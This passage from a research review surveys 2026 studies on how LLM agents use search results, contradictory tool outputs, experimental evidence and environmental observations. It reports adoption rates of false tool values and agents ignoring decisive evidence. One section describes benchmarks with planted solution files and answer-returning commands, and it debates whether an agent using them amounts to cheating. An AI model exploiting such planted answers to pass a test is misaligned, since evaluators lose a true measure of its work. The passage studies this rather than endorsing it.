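Search can still matter to whether an agent answers correctly. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave six agents 830 questions that require many searches over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents that were sufficient to derive each answer. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved at least one of these documents and others did not. The agents that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

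The second figure is strong evidence that the agents could rarely answer these questions from memory. The gap is weaker evidence of how they used the documents, because an agent that already suspects the answer can find the page by searching for that answer by name. Liu and Zhu acknowledge that they can't separate skill in searching from knowledge that guides the search.

The result also depends on how obscure the questions are. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model answered 36.65% of 3,869 questions from common search benchmarks without retrieving anything. On questions like those, a correct answer is weak evidence that an agent used its search results. In *The Library Theorem*, agents often skipped the pages on encyclopedia topics but read them when the material was unfamiliar.

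For five of Liu and Zhu's six agents, 52% to 64% of errors occurred because the agent never found a key document. The exception was Kimi K2.6, which had retrieved a key document in about three quarters of its wrong answers, excluding runs that ended without an answer. Some of those errors were trivial, since about a fifth of Kimi's wrong answers differed from the correct one mainly in formatting or added text.

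Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, reached the opposite conclusion about the main cause of failure. They tested models on 144 questions about facts that change over days or weeks. Search raised accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To diagnose the remaining failures, they reran each model with only the documents that contained the answer and, if it succeeded, again with the other search results added. Most often, the models could answer from the right documents alone but failed when conflicting ones were added.

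In a version with fixed documents, GPT-5.4 mini was right 70.8% of the time with only the correct documents, 64.6% with outdated pages added, and 55.6% with a mixture of outdated pages and pages about slightly different questions. Fabricated pages lowered accuracy further.

The two studies are compatible because their questions are hard in different ways. Liu and Zhu's questions are hard mainly because the answer is difficult to find in a large collection. The other study asks about recent changes, and news of these is easier to find but mixed with older reports, so the agent has to choose which reports to use.

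### Can an agent recover from its own wrong answer?

Wrong information can also come from earlier in the conversation. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, used the same collection of questions and documents as Liu and Zhu. They asked models to answer without searching, kept the wrong answers, and put each one back into the conversation as a tentative guess before the agent began to search.

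The hint raised the share of final answers that repeated the error from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 but rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. In these runs, the hint seems mainly to have changed which wrong answer the agents gave.

Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated the error, eight had a page with the answer in their search results, but only three opened it. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated it had found such a page.

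The researchers then intervened on about 25 questions per agent. When they put a page with the answer at the top of the first search results, the agents still opened a decisive source in fewer than half the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with supplying an irrelevant passage. Walters and colleagues also found that listing a page is a poor substitute for supplying its text.

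Nemotron gained less partly because it often failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in its context, it reached the limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct. A low score can therefore come from an agent that never finishes rather than one that ignores the evidence.

A larger experiment without search tools isolated the effect of the earlier answer. Four models received passages containing the correct answer, either alone or with their own earlier wrong answer stated confidently. Adding the wrong answer lowered Nemotron's accuracy from 73.2% to 57.2% and changed the other three models' accuracy by two points or less. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3% and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. The drop for gpt-oss-120b was more often because it declined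 to answer than because it repeated the error.

### True evidence for a different question

An agent can also rely heavily on a page and still be wrong because the page doesn't match the question. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must name the official winner of the Best Picture award. The agent finds an accurate page about the film that was first announced as the winner, and answers with that film. It uses the observation but ignores how it differs from what was asked.

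To measure this, the researchers changed the wording of benchmark questions slightly so that the answers were different. They added accurate documents about the rewritten questions to the search results, then asked the agents the original questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the XBench benchmark, where it gave the answer to the rewritten question 27% of the time.

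On the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. The added snippets appeared in all 100 runs examined for each model, but Tongyi opened at least one added document in 74 runs and Gemini in two. Tongyi opened misleading pages more often and did worse, so the number of pages an agent opens is not a reliable measure of how well it uses evidence. But on another benchmark, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% with the added documents, and in at least one case Gemini used the nearby answer as a clue to the right one.

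The researchers also tried telling GPT-5 mini to keep the question's exact conditions in view and to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. With these instructions, it gave the other question's answer 14.3% of the time, down from 20.7%, and its accuracy without the added documents stayed about the same.

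## When a tool contradicts what the model remembers, which one wins?

Agents usually follow a tool over their own memory, provided that they call the tool. Some search agents in the previous section gave an outdated answer even though the current one was in their context, but experiments that make a tool contradict a model's memory suggest that this is unusual.

Agents mostly repeated what a tool returned in two groups of experiments that seem to disagree about how much agents trust their tools. Some researchers find that agents rarely ignore a surprising result, while others find that agents trust their tools so readily that they give up correct answers for wrong ones. Repeating the tool's value counts as a success when the value is true and as a failure when the experimenter has made it false.

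### When the tool's value counts as true

ToolFailBench, Soni's benchmark that includes `get_fx_rate`, has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the agent needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from the one a model probably remembers. For example, a stock-price tool returns $247.83, but a model would likely recall about $180 from its training data. The other 250 tasks are controls, such as requests to explain a financial concept, which the model should answer without a tool.

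In each task, the model first decides whether to call a tool. If it does, it receives the prepared value and must write its final answer without making further calls. This design distinguishes models that don't call the tool from those that call it but fail to use the result. However, it also prevents a model that doubts the value from checking it.

Soni also uses the label "tool-skip" when no valid tool call ran, in addition to the labels described earlier for ignored results and added details. On the controls, the main failure is an unnecessary call. A text-matching rule and two LLM judges each label every response, and the majority label is used. The table gives the results for six of the 19 models.

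| Model | No valid call | Result ignored | Details invented | Unnecessary call (controls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Seventeen of the models ignored the result in about 1% to 5% of tasks. The two exceptions were the Llama models, which also called tools on most of the controls. These percentages cover all 750 tasks, including those where the model didn't call a tool. Counting only tasks with a tool call, we calculate that Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in about 38%, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.4 mini. A model can therefore call tools often and still ignore much of what they return.

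Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the call more often than it ignored the result, usually by a wide margin. This suggests that a model is more likely to answer from memory before a call than after one. But a skipped call doesn't prove that the model answered from memory, because the label also covers refusals, calls that the harness could not execute and, under the judges' instructions, calls to the wrong tool.

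Soni also did not test what each model would answer without the tool, so the "memorized prior" in each task is only an assumption. A model with no firm memory of a share price has no reason to reject the tool's figure. The low rates of ignored results may therefore include many tasks in which the tool did not contradict a firm memory.

The labels are uncertain by several percentage points. On average, the models used their tools correctly in 75.0% of tasks by majority vote but 71.1% by the rule alone, which can miss a correct value in unfamiliar wording. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 76.5% and 68.9%. These gaps are as large as the rate at which most models ignored results, so small differences between models are unreliable.

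The same problem affects the comparison between fields. The median rate of ignored results was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity, using the rule alone and excluding the Llama models. Models may be unusually likely to favor remembered share prices over a tool's figures, but finance was also the field where the rule and the judges agreed least.

### When the tool's value is false

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of models with a faulty calculator, giving them 300 arithmetic problems along with wrong results, like 21, 205 or −25 for (2 + 3) × 5. The models tended to copy the wrong result and did much worse than they had without a calculator. A one-line warning that the tool could make mistakes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. But when the task was only to accept or reject the calculator's output, warnings also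 made the smaller models reject many correct results.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models that made their own tool calls. The agents had a web search, a code interpreter, or a sub-agent (another language model that summarizes a document on request). The researchers changed only the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer. For a question about the German chancellor, they rewrote the search results to give the answer as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, a made-up person called Teslan Fengrave, or the number 11.

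The adoption rate is how often an agent that receives a false value uses it in its final answer. The override rate is the same rate measured only on questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without a tool. The table gives averages across the 14 models.

| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
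| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | False claim in place of a main point | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added to a correct summary | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code | Result off by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code | Result off by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The override rate is better evidence of over-trust, because an agent that doesn't know an answer has little except its tool to rely on. Even so, some web search overrides are defensible. The researchers removed the correct answer from the results they altered, so searching again was unlikely to reveal the error. It is often sensible to accept an answer when every source agrees on it and the facts may have changed since training.

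That defense is weaker for facts that cannot change. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II when given the altered results. The defense doesn't apply to arithmetic at all. GPT-5.4 mini solved 93.1% of the problems without a tool, yet it adopted the tool's false result for 49.1% of the problems it could solve.

More capable models also adopted false values. On a set of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49% to 59% and override rates of 33% to 40%. The override rates are imprecise because they cover only the questions each model answered correctly in a single attempt. For Claude Sonnet 5, the true rate could plausibly be from 14% to 55%.

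The agents sometimes noticed that a result might be wrong. Yang and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of two Qwen models. In the code runs where these models adopted a plausible false result, their reasoning referred to a conflict 88% and 96% of the time and contained the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. This is another form of noticing without acting, in which the agent doubts the observation but repeats it anyway. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of final answers that used a false value included a warning to the user, or 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, a model that gave warnings unusually often.

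### The same models in both experiments

Three models appear in both studies, which makes the comparison more direct. The search figures are for plausible wrong answers.

| Model | Ignored the tool's value (Soni) | Adopted a false search result (Yang and colleagues) | Override rate in search (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% |
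| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.3% | 61.4% | 49.5% |

These results are consistent with each other if the models follow their tools most of the time. The same tendency leads GPT-5.4 mini to use a correct share price and to repeat a false answer from a search.

After calling the tool, these models used its value in over 90% of Soni's tasks, well above the rate at which they adopted false search results. The instructions probably explain part of the gap. Soni's finance agents were told to treat the tool's return as the truth, while Yang and colleagues told their search agents only that they had a search tool. Yang and colleagues also asked about public facts, which the models often knew, and allowed repeated searches.

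An agent's instructions also change what counts as a failure. An agent told to report the tool's value fails if it substitutes its own, even if its own is more accurate. Without that instruction, a user would normally want the agent to question a result it has good reason to think is wrong.

### Is near-total agreement with a tool a fault?

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, report the most extreme deference to a tool. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to sort research papers into 40 subject areas with the help of a graph neural network, a type of model that can predict a paper's subject from the papers linked to it by citations. They divided the papers into three groups by how often linked papers shared a subject. Depending on the group, the agent's answer matched the network's for 97.6% to 99.2% of papers, but matched the answer it gave without tools for only 17% to 37%.

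The agent could also check a separate score indicating when the network was likely to be wrong. In 83% of cases, it made a single call, read the predicted subject and never looked at the score.

However, deferring to the network was usually the better choice. The network was right for 30%, 44% and 71% of papers in the three groups, while the model alone was right for 16%, 20% and 42%. An agent that favored its own answer more often, without a way to tell when that answer was better, would probably have made more mistakes.

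Wang and Vemuri argue that deference still reduced accuracy. They compared the agent with an ideal selector that knows the correct subjects and picks the best answer for each paper from the agent with the network, the agent with no tool, and an agent that could look up the subjects of linked papers. The selector was right 12 to 22 percentage points more often than the agent with the network.

This overstates how much the agent lost through its own choices, because the agent with the network had neither the lookup tool nor access to the correct subjects. The researchers also built selectors that used only information available before the answer, such as the network's confidence, and these recovered at most about a third of the gap.

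The agreement rate of 97.6% to 99.2% also depends on the model. Agents were instructed to gather evidence with tools before answering, but under matching English instructions, Mistral-7B agreed with the network on only 53% of papers and OLMo-2-7B on 60%. They were also less accurate, answering correctly for 32% and 36% of papers, compared with 49% for the network. A high rate of agreement can therefore establish over-trust only if the agent had a realistic way to do better.

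### What decides the contest?

Whether a model follows a tool or its own memory depends partly on how strongly it holds its original answer and how far the tool's answer is from it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both influences in models of that time. They asked 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, first without a document and then with one in which they had changed the answer by varying amounts.

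For three of the models, the strength of the prior could be measured as the average probability that the model assigned to the words of its unaided answer. For each 10-percentage-point increase in this probability, the rate at which the model adopted the document's value fell by about 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model. This effect is modest. Even if it held across the whole range, going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower adoption by at most about 45 points.

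Yang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Agents adopted plausible false search results for 77% of questions about fast-changing facts and 60% of questions about facts that never change. With code, they adopted 13% of false sums but 57% of false logarithms, perhaps because a model can check addition more easily. But the override rate in search was about 55% whether or not the fact could change. Agents may reject more false results about fixed facts mainly because they are more likely to know the answers.

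The size of the error often matters more. In an example from Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o had to state the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. Its own answer was 20 mg, and the correct answer was 30 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg.

Agents seem to judge an error by more than its size. In the search experiment, they accepted invented names and absurd numbers about three times as often as answers to unrelated questions. An invented name is at least the right kind of answer to a question about a chancellor, unlike the number 11. With code, they adopted 56% of plausible false results that kept the correct sign and 15% of those that reversed it. Sun and colleagues found that whether models rejected a wrong calculation depended more on how many characters had changed than on the numerical difference. Some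 of these checks may therefore respond to how a value looks, and would miss a small error with serious consequences.

A strange value can also be true, so an agent that rejects any value far from its prior will reject some of the new information the tool is there to provide.

To tell good judgment from a preference for tools, an experimenter needs to know whether the tool and the model's memory are each right. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) uses 542 short factual questions with verified answers. Each model first had to give its best guess without a tool, then answered again with a correct or incorrect tool return. This produces four cases. The percentages cover four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

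| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's guess is right** | Should give the shared answer | Should keep its own answer; did so in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases |
| **The model's guess is wrong** | Should follow the tool; did so in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases | Should report the conflict and decline; repeated the tool in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases |

The models followed the tool at nearly the same rate whether or not it was right. They gave up at least 83% of their correct answers. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the models had to answer, and giving up a lucky guess is reasonable, but luck is unlikely to explain a rate this high. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did slightly better, keeping 21% of its correct answers and following a correct tool 96% of the time.

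Varlamov and colleagues also varied how far the wrong value was from the right one. A distant value might, for example, name a person from another period or country. Distant values did not make the four instruction-tuned models significantly more likely to keep a correct answer. But when both the model's guess and the tool were wrong, every model repeated distant values less often. A model may therefore detect that a value is odd without going back to its own answer.

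Wording and presentation also affect how often a model accepts a false value. Across three wordings of the same instructions, the share of correct answers that a model kept varied by 7 to 15 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B ranked highest under one wording and lowest under another. When the same false value appeared in a retrieved passage instead of a tool's output, Qwen repeated it 35 points less often and Llama-3.1-8B 11 points less often. The other three models showed no clear change.

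Yang and colleagues found a larger difference for arithmetic. Six models adopted 40.2% of false results when they came from the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user stated the same numbers in the question. The two conditions also differed in whether the agent had a tool, so the source of the number may not fully explain the gap. For search results, how the information arrived made much less difference. A test that puts a document in the prompt, as Wu and colleagues did, may therefore poorly predict how an agent treats a tool's output.

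### Scoring both errors together

An agent that ignores its tools entirely does best on a test with only bad returns, and an agent that copies every return gets a perfect score on a test with only good ones.

A fair measure therefore needs two rates from cases where the tool and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right. Let F be how often the agent follows the tool when the tool is right, and R how often it keeps its own answer when its memory is right. If an agent follows its tool with a fixed probability p, regardless of which source is right, and otherwise answers from memory, then F = p and R = 1 − p, so F + R = 1 for any p. A total above 1 means the agent does better than this fixed policy, possibly because it relies more on its memory when it has reason to be confident.

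In the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed about 90% of correct documents, so a test with only correct documents would have rated them equal. But when shown wrong documents, GPT-4o kept 32.7% of its correct answers and Claude Opus kept 58.5%. The two rates add up to 1.23 for GPT-4o and 1.49 for Claude Opus. For the four models in the table above, the totals range from 0.96 to 1.10, close to what a fixed preference for the tool would produce. These totals are approximate, because answers that match neither the tool nor the model's memory lower them.

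The total should not replace the two rates, because it can rise even when one of them falls sharply. Varlamov and colleagues trained models on examples that favored the correct answer, whether or not it came from the tool. Mistral-7B then kept its correct answers 41.8 percentage points more often but followed correct tools 27.6 points less often. F + R rose, but these figures imply that the trained model gives more correct answers only if the tool is wrong in more than about 40% of these disagreements. Few developers would deploy a tool that unreliable. The same training improved both rates for Gemma-2-9B, which kept its correct answers 17.0 points more often and followed correct tools 5.6 points more often.

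For this reason, the researchers count a remedy as successful only if the model keeps more of its correct answers with no detectable loss in following correct tools. Two training methods met this standard, both on the same two of the four models. Instructions also had mixed effects. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to judge which source was more likely to be right made it keep 32 points more of its correct answers but follow correct tools 9 points less often. It also became 54 points less likely to decline when the tool returned an error, so a remedy for over-trust could make invented results more common. A complete evaluation would therefore also include failed calls.

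A good test would also report how often the agent receives the tool's value at all. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with their own knowledge before answering. For Qwen3-30B, adoption of plausible false answers fell only from 81.9% to 77.9%, while accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The share of runs in which the model received a false answer also fell, from about 90% to 49% (204 of 418), probably because it often answered without searching. The adoption rate leaves out runs in which the model received no false answer, so it misses much of the harm.

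Asking the models to search again with a different focus whenever a result looked wrong worked better overall. Across the six models, it lowered adoption in search from 75.4% to 70.0% and left accuracy with correct results at 94.2%. With code, adoption fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy with correct results stayed near 100%.

An agent can also say that its tool and its memory disagree. When Varlamov and colleagues had two annotators judge 100 conflicts, the annotators generally preferred answers that stated the disagreement. In a separate sample of 120 answers that models gave after a tool returned a wrong result, none stated it.

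## Do agents change course when an experiment or environment contradicts them?

In long tasks, agents often continue with a plan after an observation that should have changed it. Some seem not to notice the observation, while others notice it but can't work out what it implies. Keeping the same plan can also be reasonable, because many observations in a long task require no response.

In the single-answer tests described earlier, an agent could succeed by repeating the value the tool returned, but this rarely works in long tasks. A failed experiment may show that a hypothesis is wrong without showing what is right, so the agent has to decide what to do next. If it ignores the result, its next step in the log is the one it would have taken anyway.

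### Unused evidence in scientific work

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required inquiry, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b.

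To study the agents' reasoning, the researchers turned a sample of 626 logs into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment and commitment, then drew arrows between them. For example, an arrow from evidence to a judgment means the judgment interprets that evidence. Evidence counts as unused if no arrow leads from it to anything later.

By this measure, 68% of the logs contained unused evidence. The agent revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of the logs.

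In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂. A tool returned 20 structures with that formula, including the correct one. The agent wrote that it could see several candidates on the list, but then tested methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate. That compound's formula is C₁₆H₁₂O₂, so it can't have been on the list. The agent kept guessing structures one at a time.

In another run, the same model proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. As in the PECAM1 case, the agent noticed the contradiction but did not act on it. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted that structure anyway, reasoning that simulations can contain errors.

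These cases are convincing, but the 68% is a poor estimate of how often agents ignore evidence that matters. A single unused observation puts a whole log in that group, and every tool output counts as evidence, even a message that a file has been saved. The graphs also have no arrow from evidence directly to the next test, so an agent that passes one tool's output straight to another may appear not to have used it. This may help explain why the rate was highest in routine workflows, at 82%, and lowest in tasks that required inquiry, at 60%.

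Missing arrows can inflate the rate further. The labeling model had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, and it read only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a use of evidence much later in the run. Three experts reviewed 25 of the logs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels they checked. Their agreement supports the arrows the model drew, but is much weaker evidence about whether it missed any.

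The results by model also show that the measure is not a simple score for carelessness. Unused evidence appeared in 81% of logs for Claude, 77% for GPT-4o and 35% for gpt-oss-120b. Yet Claude also revised its hypotheses in response to contrary evidence most often, in 41% of logs, compared with 21% and 13% for the others. Claude made the most tool calls, which gave it more chances to leave an output unused. (The appendix's text gives different figures from its table, including revision rates of only 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. The table fits the headline results better.)

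The 26% is also not a success rate, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no need to revise it. In very long runs, the harness cut earlier tool outputs to 100 characters, so agents may have lost evidence before they could use it.

An experiment by the same researchers gives more direct evidence that agents stick with mistakes. They replayed most of a failed run, including its tool calls, and let the agent continue from one or two steps before the end. Agents normally solved the selected tasks 20% to 80% of the time. After the replay, the success rate fell to 12% or less on spectroscopy and ion identification tasks, but stayed at 40% or more in a machine-learning workflow. Some of the failed runs may have been impossible to recover, though. For example, earlier steps in the ion tasks could have used up the limited sample.

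### Did the agent ignore the evidence or fail to understand it?

When agents work on real scientific problems, the logs rarely make it clear whether a given observation should have changed the agent's mind. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* by building artificial organisms whose workings they knew completely. Each organism has 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent can run up to 31 experiments, blocking or boosting genes and observing the effect on three traits. It must then name the fault before trying to restore the organism to health. Because the genes are invented, the agent can't recall the answer from training.

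The agents often repaired organisms they had misdiagnosed. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. It could do this because changing a gene further along the network can compensate for the fault. The model would have received full marks on a test that scored only the repair.

Across seven models, 43 organisms had a rival fault that fitted the initial symptoms but that an available experiment could rule out. In 91% of sessions on these organisms, the agent ran at least one such experiment before its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was right in only 30% of those sessions. Some organisms had several rival faults, so ruling out one was not always enough.

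In one session, an agent suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the true fault predicted than to what a fault in G008 predicted, though none was decisive by the researchers' threshold. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then named G008, disregarding the consistent pattern in the three earlier results. When it could no longer change its answer, it ran an experiment that clearly contradicted that diagnosis.

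Gogleva and colleagues then looked for the point at which the models stopped using evidence correctly. For each of the 43 organisms, they cut off the record of one real session just before the diagnosis. All seven models read the same records, but with different amounts of help. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and the result each predicts | 97–100% |
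| The full record, two possible faults and the results each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |
| No record, so the model ran its own experiments | 9–58% |

The models could find a decisive result among a median of 22 experiments, as long as they knew what each fault predicted. They could also abandon a hypothesis when a result contradicted it. Accuracy dropped when they had to work out the predictions themselves. The lowest score was 51%, about what guessing between two faults would give. The drop was similar with records from a different model, Qwen 3.5.

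In these sessions, then, the agent probably couldn't interpret much of the evidence it left unused. This is hard to distinguish from disregard in a log, but it needs a different remedy. If an agent can't work out what its results imply, telling it to pay attention to them won't help, but supplying the predictions, perhaps from a simulator, might.

Difficulty in deriving predictions doesn't explain one result well. Qwen 3.5 chose the right fault 53% of the time when given two options, but named it 77% of the time when given none, even though the open question has dozens of possible answers. Each figure is uncertain by 12 to 14 percentage points, but if the difference is real, something else must also contribute.

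The same study also found the opposite error, in which models treated an uninformative result as evidence. When a result could not distinguish between two faults, the models recognized this only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the result. When they already had a working hypothesis, they switched to the other fault in 5 to 13 of 43 such cases. Encouraging agents to change course more readily could therefore make them react to noise.

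Running more experiments wasn't enough to solve the problem. Sessions with more experiments than usual for their model had a diagnosis rate of 26%, compared with 29% for the rest. Agents did much better when they had pushed the faulty gene or signal both up and down (71% correct) than when they had pushed it in only one direction (4%). Testing both directions may help, but an agent that already suspects the right cause is also more likely to test it thoroughly.

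### Agents that pass over a planted solution

Some observations need almost no interpretation. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs), the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, calendars and other apps, it was a command whose help text said it "returns the complete solution to this task".

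The table shows how often the solution appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in a command. The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning trained on command-line tasks.

| Benchmark | Solution appeared | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
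| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

Agents failed tasks they could have solved by using the command. With it available, gpt-oss-120b failed 57% of its AppWorld runs, although it had seen the help text in nearly all of them. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", which they define as the ability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that build a predictive model of their surroundings and improve it as they explore, but this disagreement over the term doesn't affect the measured behavior.

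A more serious objection is that agents may be right to decline a planted solution. A student who finds an answer key in an exam room should leave it alone, and a developer may want an agent to do the same. If this explained the results, the low rates would be a sign of good behavior.

To test this, Engländer and colleagues had an LLM judge read what two of the models wrote after seeing a solution they did not use. The judge found no case in which a model avoided the solution because it suspected a trap. In 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, the model said it preferred its own approach. Much more often, the model never mentioned the solution. This happened in 50% of cases for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench and 99.6% for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld.

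A model that gave no reason may still have had one, especially as the judge read only the three turns after each sighting. Terminal-Bench provides stronger evidence. There, gpt-oss-120b used the planted file at almost the same rate when it was named `README.md` (37.5%) as when it was named `solution.sh` (37.1%), though an agent that avoids answer keys has no reason to avoid a readme file. The standard prompt also told agents to investigate every file they found, so they had permission to look.

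The objection is therefore weak for Terminal-Bench but stronger for AppWorld. Running a command that returns the answer is closer to cheating than reading an unfamiliar file, and the researchers did not test a neutral name for the AppWorld command. They also give no credit to an agent that tells its user about the planted solution without opening or running it, though that may be the best response.

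The setup considerably affected how often agents used the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of runs with a low reasoning budget and 37% with a high one. A message sent when the file first appeared, asking the model to reflect on its observations, raised this to 53%. This suggests the model often failed to consider the file, and was not simply unwilling to use it.

Adding a file-editing tool, by contrast, lowered gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution on SWE-Bench Verified from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs, while the share of tasks it solved rose from 46.9% to 50.9%. A change that improves an agent's score can thus make it less responsive to unexpected information. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with a dedicated tool go straight to a familiar routine.

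### When worse observations improve the score

In an embodied task, an agent controls a physical or simulated body and must respond to the results of its movements. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, gave OpenAI's o1 control of a robot arm and a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Some parts block others, and the agent must find out which by trying to move them. The agent received a color photograph, a photograph with depth information, or an exact written description of each part's position.

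The model solved the puzzle in 80% of trials with each type of observation, but it took 15 moves to reach that rate with the exact description and 11 with ordinary photographs. It was faster with photographs even though it misjudged the result of a move more often with them (about 22% of the time, compared with 5% with the description). With only ten trials per condition, the difference in speed could be chance.

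Zenkri and Brock got a clearer result in a simulation with GPT-4o. They reversed the reported outcome of some moves, so that a part that had moved appeared not to have moved, or vice versa. The model succeeded 23.3% of the time when the reports were accurate. Its highest success rate, about 66%, came when 40% of the reports were false, which made them little better than coin tosses.

The likely reason is that false reports interrupted repetition. GPT-4o repeated a sequence of three or more moves in about 80% of trials with accurate reports, and repetition was about a quarter less common when 40% of reports were false. When a part fails to move and the report is accurate, the next observation looks the same as the last, so nothing new in the context prompts the model to try something else. The evidence is a correlation in one older model, and Zenkri and Brock present this explanation only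 as plausible. Still, the result shows why success rate alone can't measure how well an agent uses its observations.

A second problem is that blanking an observation may not remove the information in it. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) studied agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. Their best agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the game, solved 91.8% of new games. When they emptied every observation, it still solved 74.6%.

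The agent was getting much of its information from a list of permitted actions that the harness gave it at every step, which helps explain why it seemed to barely read its observations. For example, the option to take a bowl from a cabinet appears only if the bowl is there. When Chen and Chen emptied the observations and also added false options to the list, the success rate fell to 23.9%.

The agent did largely ignore reports that an action had failed. In games where some actions silently had no effect, it repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of these games, usually because it discovered the problem later, when its next action was impossible. This added an average of 7.4 steps per game. Such failures never occurred in its training, so it may not have learned how to respond to them. The models in this study were also small, and the results may not apply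 to larger ones.

### Missing and outdated screens

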